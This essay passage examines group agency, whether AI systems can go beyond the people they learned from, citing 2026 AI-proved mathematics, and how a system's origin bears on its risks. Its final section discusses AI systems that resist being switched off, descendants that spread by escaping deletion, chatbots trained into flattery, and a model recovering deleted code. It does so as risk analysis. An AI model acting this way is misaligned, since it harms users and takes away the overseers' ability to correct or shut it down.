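In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some organisations are agents in their own right. Part of their case is a puzzle about voting. Suppose a village committee has agreed to repair a footbridge only if it is unsafe and the village can afford the work.

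| | Is the bridge unsafe? | Can the village afford it? | Should we repair it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | yes | yes | yes |
| Ben | yes | no | no |
| Carol | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each member is consistent, but the majority accepts both reasons for the repair and rejects the repair. A committee that adopted the majority view on every question would therefore contradict itself. To act sensibly over time, it needs a way to keep its decisions consistent. For example, it could vote only on the reasons and let the decision follow. It would then repair the bridge, although two of its three members think it shouldn't. List and Pettit conclude that a group's views depend on those of its members but are not simply the sum of them.

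A sceptic can say that all the thinking still takes place in the members' heads. Farrell and Shalizi take this view, writing that markets, bureaucracies and current AI lack anything one could reasonably call intentionality. They seem right about markets. A market produces prices that no trader could have calculated, but it doesn't decide anything and has no procedure for keeping views consistent. A company with a board, written policies and a five-year plan is a better candidate for intentionality, because it can pursue an aim for decades while all its employees are replaced.

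Psychologists have tried to measure how intelligent groups are. In 2010 Anita Woolley and colleagues reported in *Science* that small groups which did well at one kind of task tended to do well at others, much as people do on intelligence tests. This general ability was only weakly related to how intelligent the members were, and more closely related to how well they read other people's feelings and how evenly they shared the conversation. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson later questioned whether the data showed a single general ability, and Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta found that the members' intelligence accounted for most of how well their groups did. Woolley and others then pooled data from many more groups and again found a general ability. Groups fairly clearly differ in how well they solve problems, but it is less clear that this reflects anything beyond the abilities of their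 members.

Shalizi retells a story in which a group of people acted as a computer program. In January 1956 Newell and Simon had written the Logic Theorist but had no computer to run it on. They copied its rules and memory onto index cards and gave one each to graduate students, Simon's wife and his three children, the youngest of whom was nine. Each person carried out one small part of the program when another part called for it. Together they proved the theorems, though none of them had to understand the proofs. The ability to find the proofs belonged to the arrangement of people and cards, or perhaps to Newell and Simon, who had designed it.

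Whether an aggregate is intelligent depends on how its parts work together and what they can do as a whole. A brain is an aggregate of cells that individually understand nothing, so being an aggregate does not make something unintelligent.

This removes an objection to the intelligence of language models but gives no reason to believe in it. The people who wrote a model's training text don't meet, vote or correct each other inside it, and many are dead. *A Practice Auditing Framework for Large Language Model Use* (Zhao, Li and Zhang, 2026) makes the similar point that a scientific community contains factions that defend their positions and bear the consequences of being wrong, whereas a model will generate arguments for one position today and its opposite tomorrow if users ask for them. So a language model isn't intelligent in the way a good committee is. Whether it is intelligent in some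 other way depends on how the network works, not on how many people it learned from.

### Technology and agent at once

If List and Pettit are right about companies, a thing can be both a social technology and an agent. People created the company as a legal form to pool money and coordinate work, but a particular company may also have aims and act on them. Farrell and colleagues' comparison of language models with bureaucracies would then not rule out that the models are agents. To rule it out, they would have to show that models lack the four capacities in their first premise.

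The first is perceiving the world and acting on it. A chatbot in 2023 did neither in any interesting sense. An agent that repairs software reads the files, changes them, runs the tests and sees what fails, sometimes for hours. Shalizi denies that models have goals even in the way a thermostat does, and says that telling a model to be an agent only makes it produce the kind of text that would follow a description of an agent. But some of that text is commands that a computer runs, and the results affect what the model does next. An agent that keeps editing a program until the tests pass is using feedback to adjust its actions, as a thermostat does, though in far more varied ways.

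Models can also form and revise an account of something new, at least within a single task, as Astra did in the ARC-AGI-3 games. These discoveries don't normally change the models' parameters, so the models can't use them later unless somebody records them or trains the models on them. A person with severe amnesia has a similar handicap and can still be an intelligent agent.

Training has also changed. In 2023 Yiu and colleagues contrasted typical language models with systems that seek truth, among which they included reinforcement learning systems, especially those that build models of their surroundings. Developers now train language models by reinforcement learning too, so Farrell and colleagues' claim that the models have no conception of truth and falsity fits pretraining better than later training, as does the description of them as stochastic parrots.

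Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, distinguishes passing on information reliably from understanding the reasons that make it true, and thinks models do only the first. That may well be right when a model states the date of a battle, but it is harder to defend when a model finds a new proof, because a proof consists of reasons.

There is least evidence that models can form new goals. Agents routinely set intermediate goals, such as finding out why a test fails before fixing it, but the task usually comes from a person. Farrell and colleagues noted in 2025 that even the newest reasoning models regularly start from a conversation with a human user. Relying on people for tasks limits a model's autonomy more than its intelligence, as it did for the wartime codebreaker whose superiors chose which messages to decode.

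In a 2026 comment in *Nature*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks went further and argued that current systems already have human-level intelligence. Their claim is compatible with much of the cultural technology view. A system could match people at a wide range of intellectual work and still be, for most of its users, a new way to access what other people have written. Librarians also provide that access, and they are certainly agents. But librarians have desires of their own, and there is still little reason to think that language models do.

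## Whether a system can go beyond the people it learned from

Librarians sometimes write books of their own. People who see a language model as a library, or as a cultural technology, often say that it could never do the same, because it can only give back what people put into it. This resembles Lovelace's objection, with the authors of the training text in place of the programmer. The reasoning behind it is usually something like this:

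1. A language model learns by imitating what people have written.
2. An imitator can't do better than the people it imitates.
3. So a language model can't do better than the people it learned from.

The first premise fits pretraining but leaves out reinforcement learning. The second seems obvious only if we picture a pupil copying one teacher. A pupil who copies a thousand teachers could do better than any of them, either because their mistakes differ or because each teacher knows something the others don't.

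### Averaging out errors

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet worked out how often a majority vote gives the right answer. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each voter has the same chance of choosing the right one, independently of the others. If three voters are each right 60 per cent of the time, all three are right in 0.6³ = 21.6 per cent of cases, and exactly two are right in 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 43.2 per cent. The majority is therefore right 64.8 per cent of the time, which is already better than any one of them. Larger groups do better still, as long as each voter is right more often than not:

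| Number of voters | Majority is right if each voter is right 60% of the time | Majority is right if each voter is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

The theorem also requires the voters to be independent. If 100 of the 101 voters copy the remaining one, the majority is right only 60 per cent of the time.

Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, found a similar effect in chess. They trained networks to predict the next move in records of human games, much as a language model predicts the next token. One network was trained only on games between players rated 1000 or lower, and another only on games between players rated 1300 or lower. Both networks earned higher ratings than any player they had learned from.

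They did so only at a low temperature. Temperature is a setting that controls how a model chooses from its predictions. At temperature 1, the network plays each move as often as it predicts a person would. As the temperature falls, it plays the most likely move more often. If the network gives a move probability p, its chance of playing that move at temperature T is proportional to p^(1/T).

Suppose that in some position 40 per cent of players find the right move and the rest split evenly among three different blunders. A network that has learned these proportions plays the right move 40 per cent of the time at temperature 1, 57 per cent at 0.5 and 99.7 per cent at 0.1. At 0.1 it almost always plays well in a position that most of the players got wrong, because they made different mistakes. Zhang and colleagues proved that low temperatures produce an implicit majority vote of this kind, and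 that learning from one player can be enough if that player's mistakes are uniformly random.

A third network learned from players rated up to 1500 and failed to outplay them. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of diversity in the games. A player rated 1000 often plays like a stronger player who makes random slips, and a vote removes those slips. Players rated 1500 seem to share more of their weaknesses.

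The chess networks are a counterexample to the second premise, since they learned by imitation alone. But averaging can't correct a mistake that most people make. If 60 per cent of players fall into the same trap, a network at low temperature will fall into it nearly every time. The same should apply to a popular misconception in a language model's training text. Even when averaging works, each move is one that some of the players would have made, so the method makes play more reliable without adding new ideas.

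### Combining what no single person knew

In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some medical papers described how fish oil changes the blood, while others described similar properties of the blood in Raynaud's syndrome, a disorder that restricts circulation to the fingers. The two groups of researchers did not cite each other. Swanson combined their findings and suggested fish oil as a treatment. The idea was implicit in the papers, but none of their authors had thought of it.

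Language models learn from far more fields than one person can follow, so they ought to be good at this. An early proof about prime numbers suggests that they are. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is that all the points where the zeta function equals zero, apart from some trivial ones, lie on one line. Mathematicians knew that none of these points was as much as 1/2 away from the line, but nobody could replace 1/2 with a smaller number. In October 2026 OpenAI published a proof by one of its models that none is more than 3/8 away, a weaker result known as the quasi-Riemann hypothesis.

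Mathematicians had expected a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis to need new concepts. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), the AI's proof needed none. Alexander Dunn, who had developed some of the proof's techniques with Maksym Radziwiłł, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

The computer scientist Henry Yuen had a similar experience with an OpenAI proof about quantum games. He writes in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that the proof starts where his own paper stopped. It then gets past the limits of his method with techniques that he thinks specialists in other branches of mathematics probably know "in some collective fashion". He learned little from the model's written reasoning about how it found these techniques, because the reasoning states the problem and then makes "a leap of intuition".

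*What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) looks for such borrowings in 38 of the 372 groups of papers that OpenAI released that October. One proof takes a 2009 theorem about what simple circuits can compute and applies it to a question about the prime factors of whole numbers. Another applies a 1983 theorem about maps in infinite-dimensional spaces to a long-standing question in group theory. Xie relied on AI readings of the papers and an incomplete search of earlier literature, so the judgments about what is new are provisional.

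Dunn and Radziwiłł knew their own techniques but did not know that the quasi-Riemann hypothesis was true, and nobody knew the connection between the ideas. This is a reply to defenders of the claim who say that a model which combines human ideas is still only giving human ideas back. People also make most of their discoveries from parts that others supplied, so a standard strict enough to exclude these proofs would exclude much of human mathematics.

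As Turing said about surprise, people who accept a fact don't automatically see all its consequences. This also answers the more philosophical objection that a theorem is never new, because it follows from axioms people have already written down.

### Learning from trial and error

A system can also use trial and error to learn things that its human teachers never knew. The clearest early example is AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go that David Silver and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind described in a 2017 paper in *Nature*. It started with the rules and random play and learned only from games against itself. After three days it beat an earlier version by 100 games to none. That version had learned partly from human games and had defeated Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016.

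In each position, AlphaGo Zero's network estimated which moves were promising and which player was likely to win. A search program used these estimates to look ahead through many continuations, and usually chose a better move than the network would have alone. Training then adjusted the network to match the search's choice and the final result of the game. The improved network made the next search better, so the program could keep generating slightly better moves to train on.

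Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same kind to imitate strong human players. This network predicted human moves better than the self-taught player did, but the self-taught player was beating it within a day. The self-taught player rediscovered many standard sequences of moves and later preferred some that people had not used. It also learned some things in a different order from people, and was slow to grasp the ladder, a capturing sequence that human beginners learn in their first lessons.

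Go suits this method unusually well. When a program plays itself, one side wins every game, even if both sides play at random, so there is always some successful play to reinforce. Language models have to learn from human text before they succeed at anything, but after that they can train on problems whose answers can be checked, much as the rules of Go determine who won.

Mathematicians can now write proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a small program checks every step. The program accepts a valid proof even if no person could have found it or would have liked it. Developers can therefore reward a model for proofs that pass, just as they reward it for code that passes its tests. This allows a model to learn methods that don't appear in its training text, because people have to decide what counts as success but don't have to know how to achieve it.

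### Discoveries in mathematics and computer science

It is hard to tell from a finished proof whether its ideas came from combining human work or from trial and error. But the results of late 2026 show that models can find things nobody knew.

On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge, of Anthropic, announced a proof of a generalised form of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had worked on with the company's model Claude. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, mocks the old description of language models as "stochastic parrots", and Aaronson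 soon added a note for readers who missed the joke.

On 23 November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026). A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest way to connect a network, such as a set of villages that need power lines. The new algorithm always finds one in time proportional to the number of possible connections, without making random choices. Whether this could be done had been an open problem for decades. The three authors wrote that the algorithm's main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", in this case GPT-6.2 Astra. They checked, simplified and clarified the work. On the same day, Anthropic and OpenAI released separate proofs of a 1970s conjecture about which formulas are hard to compute, as Aaronson describes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

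OpenAI followed on 4 December with a disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, again by one of its models. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (December 2026) explains that the model constructed "exotic" spheres. The points of such a space can be matched with those of an ordinary four-dimensional sphere without tearing, but every such match leaves a crease somewhere. The conjecture was that no such spaces exist.

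### What was new about matrix multiplication

The result on matrix multiplication shows most clearly what a model added to human work, because several groups of mathematicians have analysed part of it in detail. A matrix is a table of numbers. Multiplying two matrices with n rows and n columns by the school method takes n³ multiplications of single numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Splitting larger matrices into blocks and applying his method repeatedly takes only about n^2.81 multiplications, since log₂ 7 is about 2.81.

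The exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, is the lowest power of n that any method can approach. Every method has to produce n² numbers, so ω is at least 2, and many researchers expected it to be 2. By 2024, researchers had shown that it is below 2.3714. In October 2026, OpenAI published a model's proof that ω is at most 9/4, or 2.25.

The proof uses polynomials, such as 3 + 5x. Multiplying two polynomials with *a* coefficients each takes *a*² multiplications by the school method, but an old method, interpolation, needs only 2*a* − 1. It evaluates both polynomials at 2*a* − 1 points, multiplies the pairs of values, and finds the polynomial that fits the results. Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026), in *Multiplying matrices via polynomials*, explain how this helps with matrices. Multiplying a polynomial by a number works the same way as multiplying a row of a matrix by a number, so if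 one can break large polynomial products into simple enough pieces, the pieces are matrix products.

Without the technicalities, the calculation runs as follows:

1. In bulk, a polynomial product that costs about 2a multiplications can do matrix work that would take a^(4/3) multiplications by the school method. With a = 1,000, about 2,000 multiplications do the work of 10,000.
2. A product of two n-by-n matrices takes n³ multiplications by the school method and about n^ω by the best method. So work that takes w multiplications by the school method takes about w^(ω/3) by the best one.
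3. The best method can't cost more than the one in step 1, so a^(4ω/9) is at most about 2a.
4. For very large a, that is possible only if 4ω/9 is at most 1, so ω is at most 9/4.

Much of this came from people. Interpolation is centuries old. In the 1980s, Strassen developed the theory that makes "in bulk" precise. In *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*, Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026) also trace parts of their version to Arnold Schönhage's 1981 work and to a 1990 paper by Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd. Xie adds that the general plan resembles that of a 2026 paper by Alman and Li, which the proof does not cite.

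The model's proof is new mainly in how it breaks down polynomial products and uses the pieces. One step fits three small polynomial products into a single larger one, where an obvious approach would fit only two. Another handles products that share an input. Earlier methods could keep at most one product for each shared variable and had to discard most of them, whereas the new step keeps them all with a small fixed overhead. Xie found the components of this step in earlier work but found no earlier work that combined them this way. Amanov and colleagues say simply that the proof uses "new ideas".

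Mathematicians quickly put those ideas to use. The original proof showed that fast methods exist but didn't give one. In *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, Pass (2026) isolated and generalised one of the proof's constructions and used it to build an explicit algorithm. Amanov and colleagues extended the bound to other number systems and showed that no combination of these ingredients can give a bound lower than 9/4.

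In November OpenAI published a second proof, which shows that no method can do better, so ω is exactly 9/4. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) explains that the proof begins by supposing a faster method exists. One could use that method to keep shrinking a certain kind of network, which checks whether all the words in a list are different. A separate proof sets a minimum size for these networks, and repeated shrinking would take them below it, so the faster method can't exist.

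This second proof surprised specialists more than the first. Aaronson (2026) writes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he had never expected proving that ω is above 2 to be much easier than settling whether P equals NP, the most famous open problem in computer science. He also recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that ω was 2. A system that could only average its contributors' opinions would have given the same answer as those colleagues.

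### How new the new ideas are

A clever combination of known steps is less original than an idea with no close predecessor. Xie puts a few of OpenAI's proofs in the more original class, including one of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many problems are hard to solve even approximately. The proof relies on a new kind of code in which random noise almost never changes the intended message but shows up in a large class of simple tests. In 2018, three researchers proposed a different way around the obstacle that this code overcomes, but could not make it work.

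The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had been trying to prove this conjecture for years. In a message that her husband quotes in Aaronson (2026), *The Mathocalypse*, she writes that the proof "feels like something written by someone who's on psychedelics". She complains of unclear passages and a lot of name-dropping of earlier work. The proof sounds like more than a restatement of what experts in the field already thought.

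However, Xie found no new theory on the scale of those that have reorganised whole branches of mathematics. The models invented techniques for particular proofs. Xie also found several methods that closely resemble earlier work that the papers don't mention. In one case, the model's summary of its reasoning cites a pair of researchers six times, but the finished paper leaves them out. Specialists who read the papers may therefore find that some apparent inventions were borrowed.

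### Who the author is

Mathematicians disagree about who should get credit for such work. Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (November 2026) reports that about half of new mathematics papers disclose some contribution from AI. The Leiden Declaration, which thousands of mathematicians have signed, reserves credit for people. OpenAI signs its papers as a company, while Anthropic names Claude as an author. Khanna, Putterman and Song signed their own names and credited the model in the text.

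Part of the disagreement is about whether an author is whoever had the ideas or whoever answers for the work and has to correct it if it is wrong. If Khanna and colleagues describe their paper accurately, GPT-6.2 Astra is the author in the first sense and they are the authors in the second. A rule that only people can be authors makes sense as a rule about responsibility, but it is not evidence about who had the ideas.

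Crediting the company also leaves open where its model's ideas came from. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, sometimes predict infinite speeds. According to Scientific American, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took up the problem after learning that he and Alpöge were using a particular method on a related problem. OpenAI denied this. If a person had suggested the method, the model would have contributed less, though it would still have had to complete a proof that nobody else had.

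### Work that is hard to check

All these discoveries are in fields where a computer can check the answer. Evidence from other kinds of work is much less favourable. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own research and had people grade the results. No model reached the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra, the model behind the spanning tree algorithm, averaged 65 per cent against that standard, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings.

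One would expect this from a system that can only return what it learned. The sample is small and comes from one organisation, and an employee knows things about Epoch's standards that a model may not. Still, the same model can produce a new algorithm but fall back on familiar ideas when it writes a research report, so the difference probably depends partly on the kind of task.

Trial and error is a likely explanation. A model can attempt a proof thousands of times and learn from the results, but nobody can score a research agenda that way. DeepSeek's method of grading against a rubric works only as far as the grader can recognise good work. Epoch found that the models preferred their own output to better work by people. A model with that bias would be a poor judge of whether it had improved on the people it learned from.

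*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. The gap can widen even if AI improves at both, as long as it improves faster on verifiable tasks. But it does mean that originality in work on the Riemann hypothesis is not a sign that models will be equally original in history or public policy.

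Even in mathematics, some of the work is open-ended, such as deciding which questions are worth asking. People posed all the famous problems that models solved in 2026. There are small exceptions. The model that proved the Unique Games Conjecture did so as a step towards a different problem, although the conjecture was already well known. A result about the zeta function that Anthropic published in August was an unintended by-product of a request to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

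Understanding is also hard to score. In September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, signed *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao and colleagues, 2026). They accepted that AI can solve major problems but said that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal, which is understanding. Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as about 17 million lines of Lean code, with no explanatory paper. TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) calls it unreadable to humans. Lean can confirm that every line follows, but not that the proof helps anyone understand prime numbers better.

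### What is left of the claim

A system can perform better than the people it learned from, as the chess networks did without reinforcement learning. It can also find out things those people didn't know. Nobody knew the exponent of matrix multiplication before a system found it, and many experts expected a different answer. Whether a system can have a new idea is harder to test, because most new ideas contain old ones. But the spanning tree algorithm and the code in the Unique Games proof are the sort of thing we would call new ideas if a person had come up with them.

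The language models behind these proofs still depended on people, since they began with human mathematics and worked on human questions. No one has repeated in mathematics what AlphaGo Zero did in Go, which it learned from the rules alone. It is also plausible that today's models mostly return ideas people already had on questions where nobody can quickly tell whether an answer is good. Better ways of judging open-ended work could change that, even if the models kept learning from the same human writing.

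## How a system's origin could bear on its risks

A system that can surpass the people it learned from could also do harm that they could not have done. The question of whether its origin makes such harm more or less likely resembles the ethical question of how people should treat artificial minds.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answered the ethical question with two principles about moral status in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2014). A being has moral status if it counts morally in its own right. A mouse has moral status, unlike a rock, so people can wrong it by hurting it for no good reason. Under the first principle, two beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience have the same moral status even if they differ in substrate. Under the second, this holds even if they came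 into existence in different ways.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky compare discrimination by substrate to discrimination by skin colour. They also point out that even opponents of human cloning generally accept that a cloned child would have the same moral status as any other infant. Neither argument implies that a computer could be conscious. Origin can still affect moral status indirectly. A medical procedure that caused a fetus to develop without a brain would affect the child's moral status, but only because the brain was missing, and a child who lacked a brain from natural causes would have the same status.

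Origin may also affect who has duties to a being. Parents owe their own child things they don't owe other children, and the makers of an artificial mind might similarly have special duties to it. *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* concludes that people would probably owe more to human-grade AIs than to human strangers.

### The argument that origin is irrelevant

A similar principle about danger seems easier to defend, because it doesn't depend on consciousness:

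1. The harm a system does depends on what it can do, what it aims at and where people have placed it.
2. Two systems that are alike in all three respects would do the same harm, even if one evolved and engineers built the other.
3. So once we know these three things, a system's history adds nothing to our estimate of the danger.

In this argument, a system's aims are the results its behaviour steers towards, whether or not it has purposes of its own. A chess program aims at checkmate in this sense. A system's placement includes which accounts it can use, whether it can reach the internet and who is watching it.

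The accidental copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro on a scrambled disk, imagined earlier, would be no safer than the original, because it would give a burglar who asked for advice exactly the same answer.

The conclusion is useful only to someone who knows all three things, and one of them, the system's aims, is hard to observe. Bostrom and Yudkowsky use a toaster to explain why. The designer has pictured what will happen to bread near the heating element, but a cloth put in the toaster may catch fire. When a system works in thousands of situations, nobody can picture them all in advance. Deep Blue's programmers couldn't predict its moves, only that the moves would tend towards a win. To know whether a general system is safe, people therefore have to find out what it is trying to do, but two systems that have been equally helpful so far may be trying to do different things.

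### History as evidence about aims

Whether a climbing rope holds depends on its fibres and the load. But battery acid can weaken nylon without leaving a visible mark, so a sensible climber asks where a second-hand rope has been. If climbers could see the damage, they wouldn't need to know the rope's history.

A system's origin can be evidence about its aims in the same way. Suppose a test catches 80 per cent of badly aimed systems and passes every sound one, and testers apply it to 1,000 systems from each of two origins. The proportions of badly aimed systems here are invented:

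| | First origin: 10% badly aimed | Second origin: 1% badly aimed |
|---|---|---|
| Badly aimed systems | 100 | 10 |
| Badly aimed systems that pass | 20 | 2 |
| Sound systems that pass | 900 | 990 |
| Share of passing systems that are badly aimed | 2.2% | 0.2% |

Among systems that pass the same test, one from the first origin is about eleven times as likely to be badly aimed as one from the second. To reduce the share of badly aimed systems among those that pass from the first origin to about 0.2 per cent, the testers would need a test that catches 98 per cent of badly aimed systems. The better the test, the less origin matters, and with a perfect test it would not matter at all.

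Nobody knows the real percentage risk for systems of any origin, and even estimates of the overall danger are personal judgements. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has estimated a 10 to 20 per cent risk of human extinction from AI within the next few decades. *'We're creating alien beings'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, called this figure "not grounded on science". Hinton replied that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific, and that nobody would board a bus that had a 10 per cent chance of crashing. The bus comparison is a good reason to take rough estimates seriously, but it doesn't help anyone decide which kinds of system should get higher ones.

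Testing a system more carefully because of how it learned doesn't imply that it matters less morally, so it need not conflict with Bostrom and Yudkowsky's principles. It would be unjust to treat a person as a suspect because of their ancestry, but a model's training is more like a person's education and work history, which employers may ask about.

### Why intelligence is a poor guide to aims

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) defends the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A system could have this skill to a superhuman degree and want only to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. If so, a highly intelligent system would not necessarily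 work out what was right and do it. People could not then judge its aims from its intelligence alone, and its history might matter.

David Hume's view that beliefs alone can't move anyone to act gives the thesis some support. A swindler, for example, may fully understand that a pensioner will suffer and not care. But Bostrom doesn't rely on Hume, because even if nobody could fully grasp a moral truth without being moved by it, a system might be superb at planning and unable to grasp such truths. It could still carry out its plans even if a critic called it irrational.

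The thesis that intelligence and goals are independent has exceptions. A very simple system may be unable to hold complicated goals, and an intelligent one that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. More importantly, the thesis is only about which combinations are possible. It gives no reason to expect that the next powerful system will have a goal like counting grains of sand. Because people can't infer a system's goals from its intelligence alone, evidence such as how the system came about becomes more useful for judging which goals are likely.

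Bostrom suggests three ways to predict the aims of a superintelligent system, two of which depend on its origin. If its designers are competent enough to give it the goal they want, we can expect it to pursue that goal. If it is a copy of a human mind, it may inherit that person's motives.

An agent with almost any long-term goal has a reason to stay in existence and keep that goal, because otherwise it is less likely to achieve it. A system that counts grains of sand and one that aims to cure malaria could both resist people who tried to switch them off. If this is true of nearly all capable agents, a system's origin matters less to its risks, because very different goals lead to the same conflict. The reasoning is weaker for systems whose goals end with the current task, and a system whose main goal was for people to stay in charge would have a strong reason to let them switch it off.

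The same reasoning suggests that a system's first aims could last. Bostrom and Yudkowsky observe that Gandhi would have refused a pill that made him want to kill people, because he didn't want people to die. A system able to rewrite itself might preserve the aims it started with. This would be reassuring if its makers had got those aims right, but if they hadn't, their mistake would be very hard to correct.

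### Natural selection and domestication

Bostrom thinks an artificial mind could have stranger motives than an intelligent alien. The alien would presumably have evolved, so it might well care about food, injury and offspring, and perhaps about its reputation if it belonged to a social species. An artificial mind need not care about any of these.

According to Boudry and Friederich's *The Selfish Machine?*, Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun argue that people want to dominate because natural selection favoured ancestors who did. On this view, there is no reason to expect the same drive in machines, which have no such ancestry. Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, partly agrees. He expects digital minds to be less susceptible to war because they did not evolve, but adds that people probably couldn't stop a digital superintelligence that ever did want to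 take control.

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, replies that AI systems will evolve too. The biologist Richard Lewontin held that natural selection needs only three conditions: individuals vary, some survive and reproduce better than others, and offspring resemble their parents. AI systems differ, some succeed in the market, and developers copy the features of the successful ones. Hendrycks expects this competition to favour selfish systems, as natural selection often favours selfish behaviour in animals.

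Boudry and Friederich answer that dog breeding meets the same three conditions. Breeders choose which dogs reproduce, and if they choose gentle ones, competition between dogs produces gentleness. Developers can also foresee some of the effects of a change, redesign a system from scratch and borrow ideas from rivals, none of which happens in natural selection, so competition in a market differs from competition in the wild. But Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems could "go feral" by reproducing without human supervision, and would then be very dangerous.

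This answer seems right about who does the selecting, but breeders don't always select wisely. People who bred dogs for flat faces also gave them breathing trouble, and customers who enjoy compliments may select for chatbots that flatter them. The feral case also shows that a good origin doesn't guarantee that later generations will be safe. A system that people bred for obedience could have descendants that spread because they escaped deletion.

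### Aims that nobody chose

In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare training with natural selection to reach a much darker conclusion. A squirrel hoards nuts because of an inherited urge, not a plan for the winter. Its ancestors lacked the brains to make such a plan, but those with the urge survived more often, so it spread. People's taste for sugar similarly led our ancestors to nourishing food, but it now leads many of us to food that harms us.

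Yudkowsky and Soares think gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters in training, works in much the same way. It strengthens whatever produces good scores, which may not be what the developers intended. For instance, developers who want a helpful model may reward answers that users like, but a model that aims at approval would get the same rewards. Yudkowsky and Soares think this explains why some chatbots flatter users even when it harms them. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that a small difference between what people pursued and what was good for them became a big one once they had the technology to make Oreos. He expects the helpfulness of today's AI to break down in a similar way as systems become more powerful. In the book's scenario, a superintelligence pursues something that looks pointless to us, and human extinction is a side effect.

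Yudkowsky and Soares call AIs "grown" rather than crafted. Trott, in *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?*, likes some aspects of the metaphor but is wary of applying it uncritically, because a good deal is known about training. Researchers know what a model learns to predict and how each step changes its parameters, and for some models they also know what text was used for training. In *Why does gradient descent matter?*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that experts may know a great deal about the growing process, but think very little is known about the inner workings of what it produces.

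There is good evidence that training can produce unwanted tendencies. For example, Composer 2.5 recovered deleted code from a cache file. The prediction of extinction also requires that these tendencies persist in far more capable systems, that developers fail to correct them, and that the systems gain enough power to act on them.

The comparison with natural selection also has limits. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, objects to using it to predict how AI abilities will grow. What animals learn during their lives is lost when they die, and selection only slightly changes the balance of traits in the next generation, whereas training adjusts the network itself at every step. Pope's argument is about abilities, but the difference may matter for aims too. Developers can notice an unwanted tendency in a model and train against it before release, while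 no one oversaw natural selection to correct traits such as people's taste for sugar.

### What human text might pass on

A language model learns from human writing, which is full of promises, apologies, laws and arguments about fairness. On one view, this makes the model more likely to share human concepts and norms than a mind that started from nothing.

In *If AIs are trained on human data*, Yudkowsky and Soares consider whether such training makes a system more likely to care about the right things, and reply, "Yes, but this doesn't help much." They compare it to asking monkeys with typewriters for one act of *Hamlet* instead of all of Shakespeare, which improves the chances enormously but leaves them hopeless. In their view, a system has to care about the right things in exactly the right way, and training it on text that contains the words "love" and "kindness" does not come close to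 ensuring that.

*Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* also distinguishes predicting behaviour from sharing the motives behind it. Nobody has to get drunk to predict what drunk people will say, and a system can likewise imitate a friend without being friendly. The paper argues that natural selection produced real friends because everything it passes on has to fit into a genome of about 750 megabytes, and genes for real friendliness took up less room than a complete guide to faking it. A large network has room for many separate patterns of friendly talk, so training puts less pressure on it to develop real friendliness.

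The point about drunkenness is right, but the account of squirrels and sugar may not apply to language models. Evolution had to give animals crude urges because they needed to eat before they could understand nutrition. A language model learns concepts first. Pretraining has already given it a detailed concept of honesty by the time developers start to reward it for being honest, and it may be easier for training to build on that concept than to create a crude substitute.

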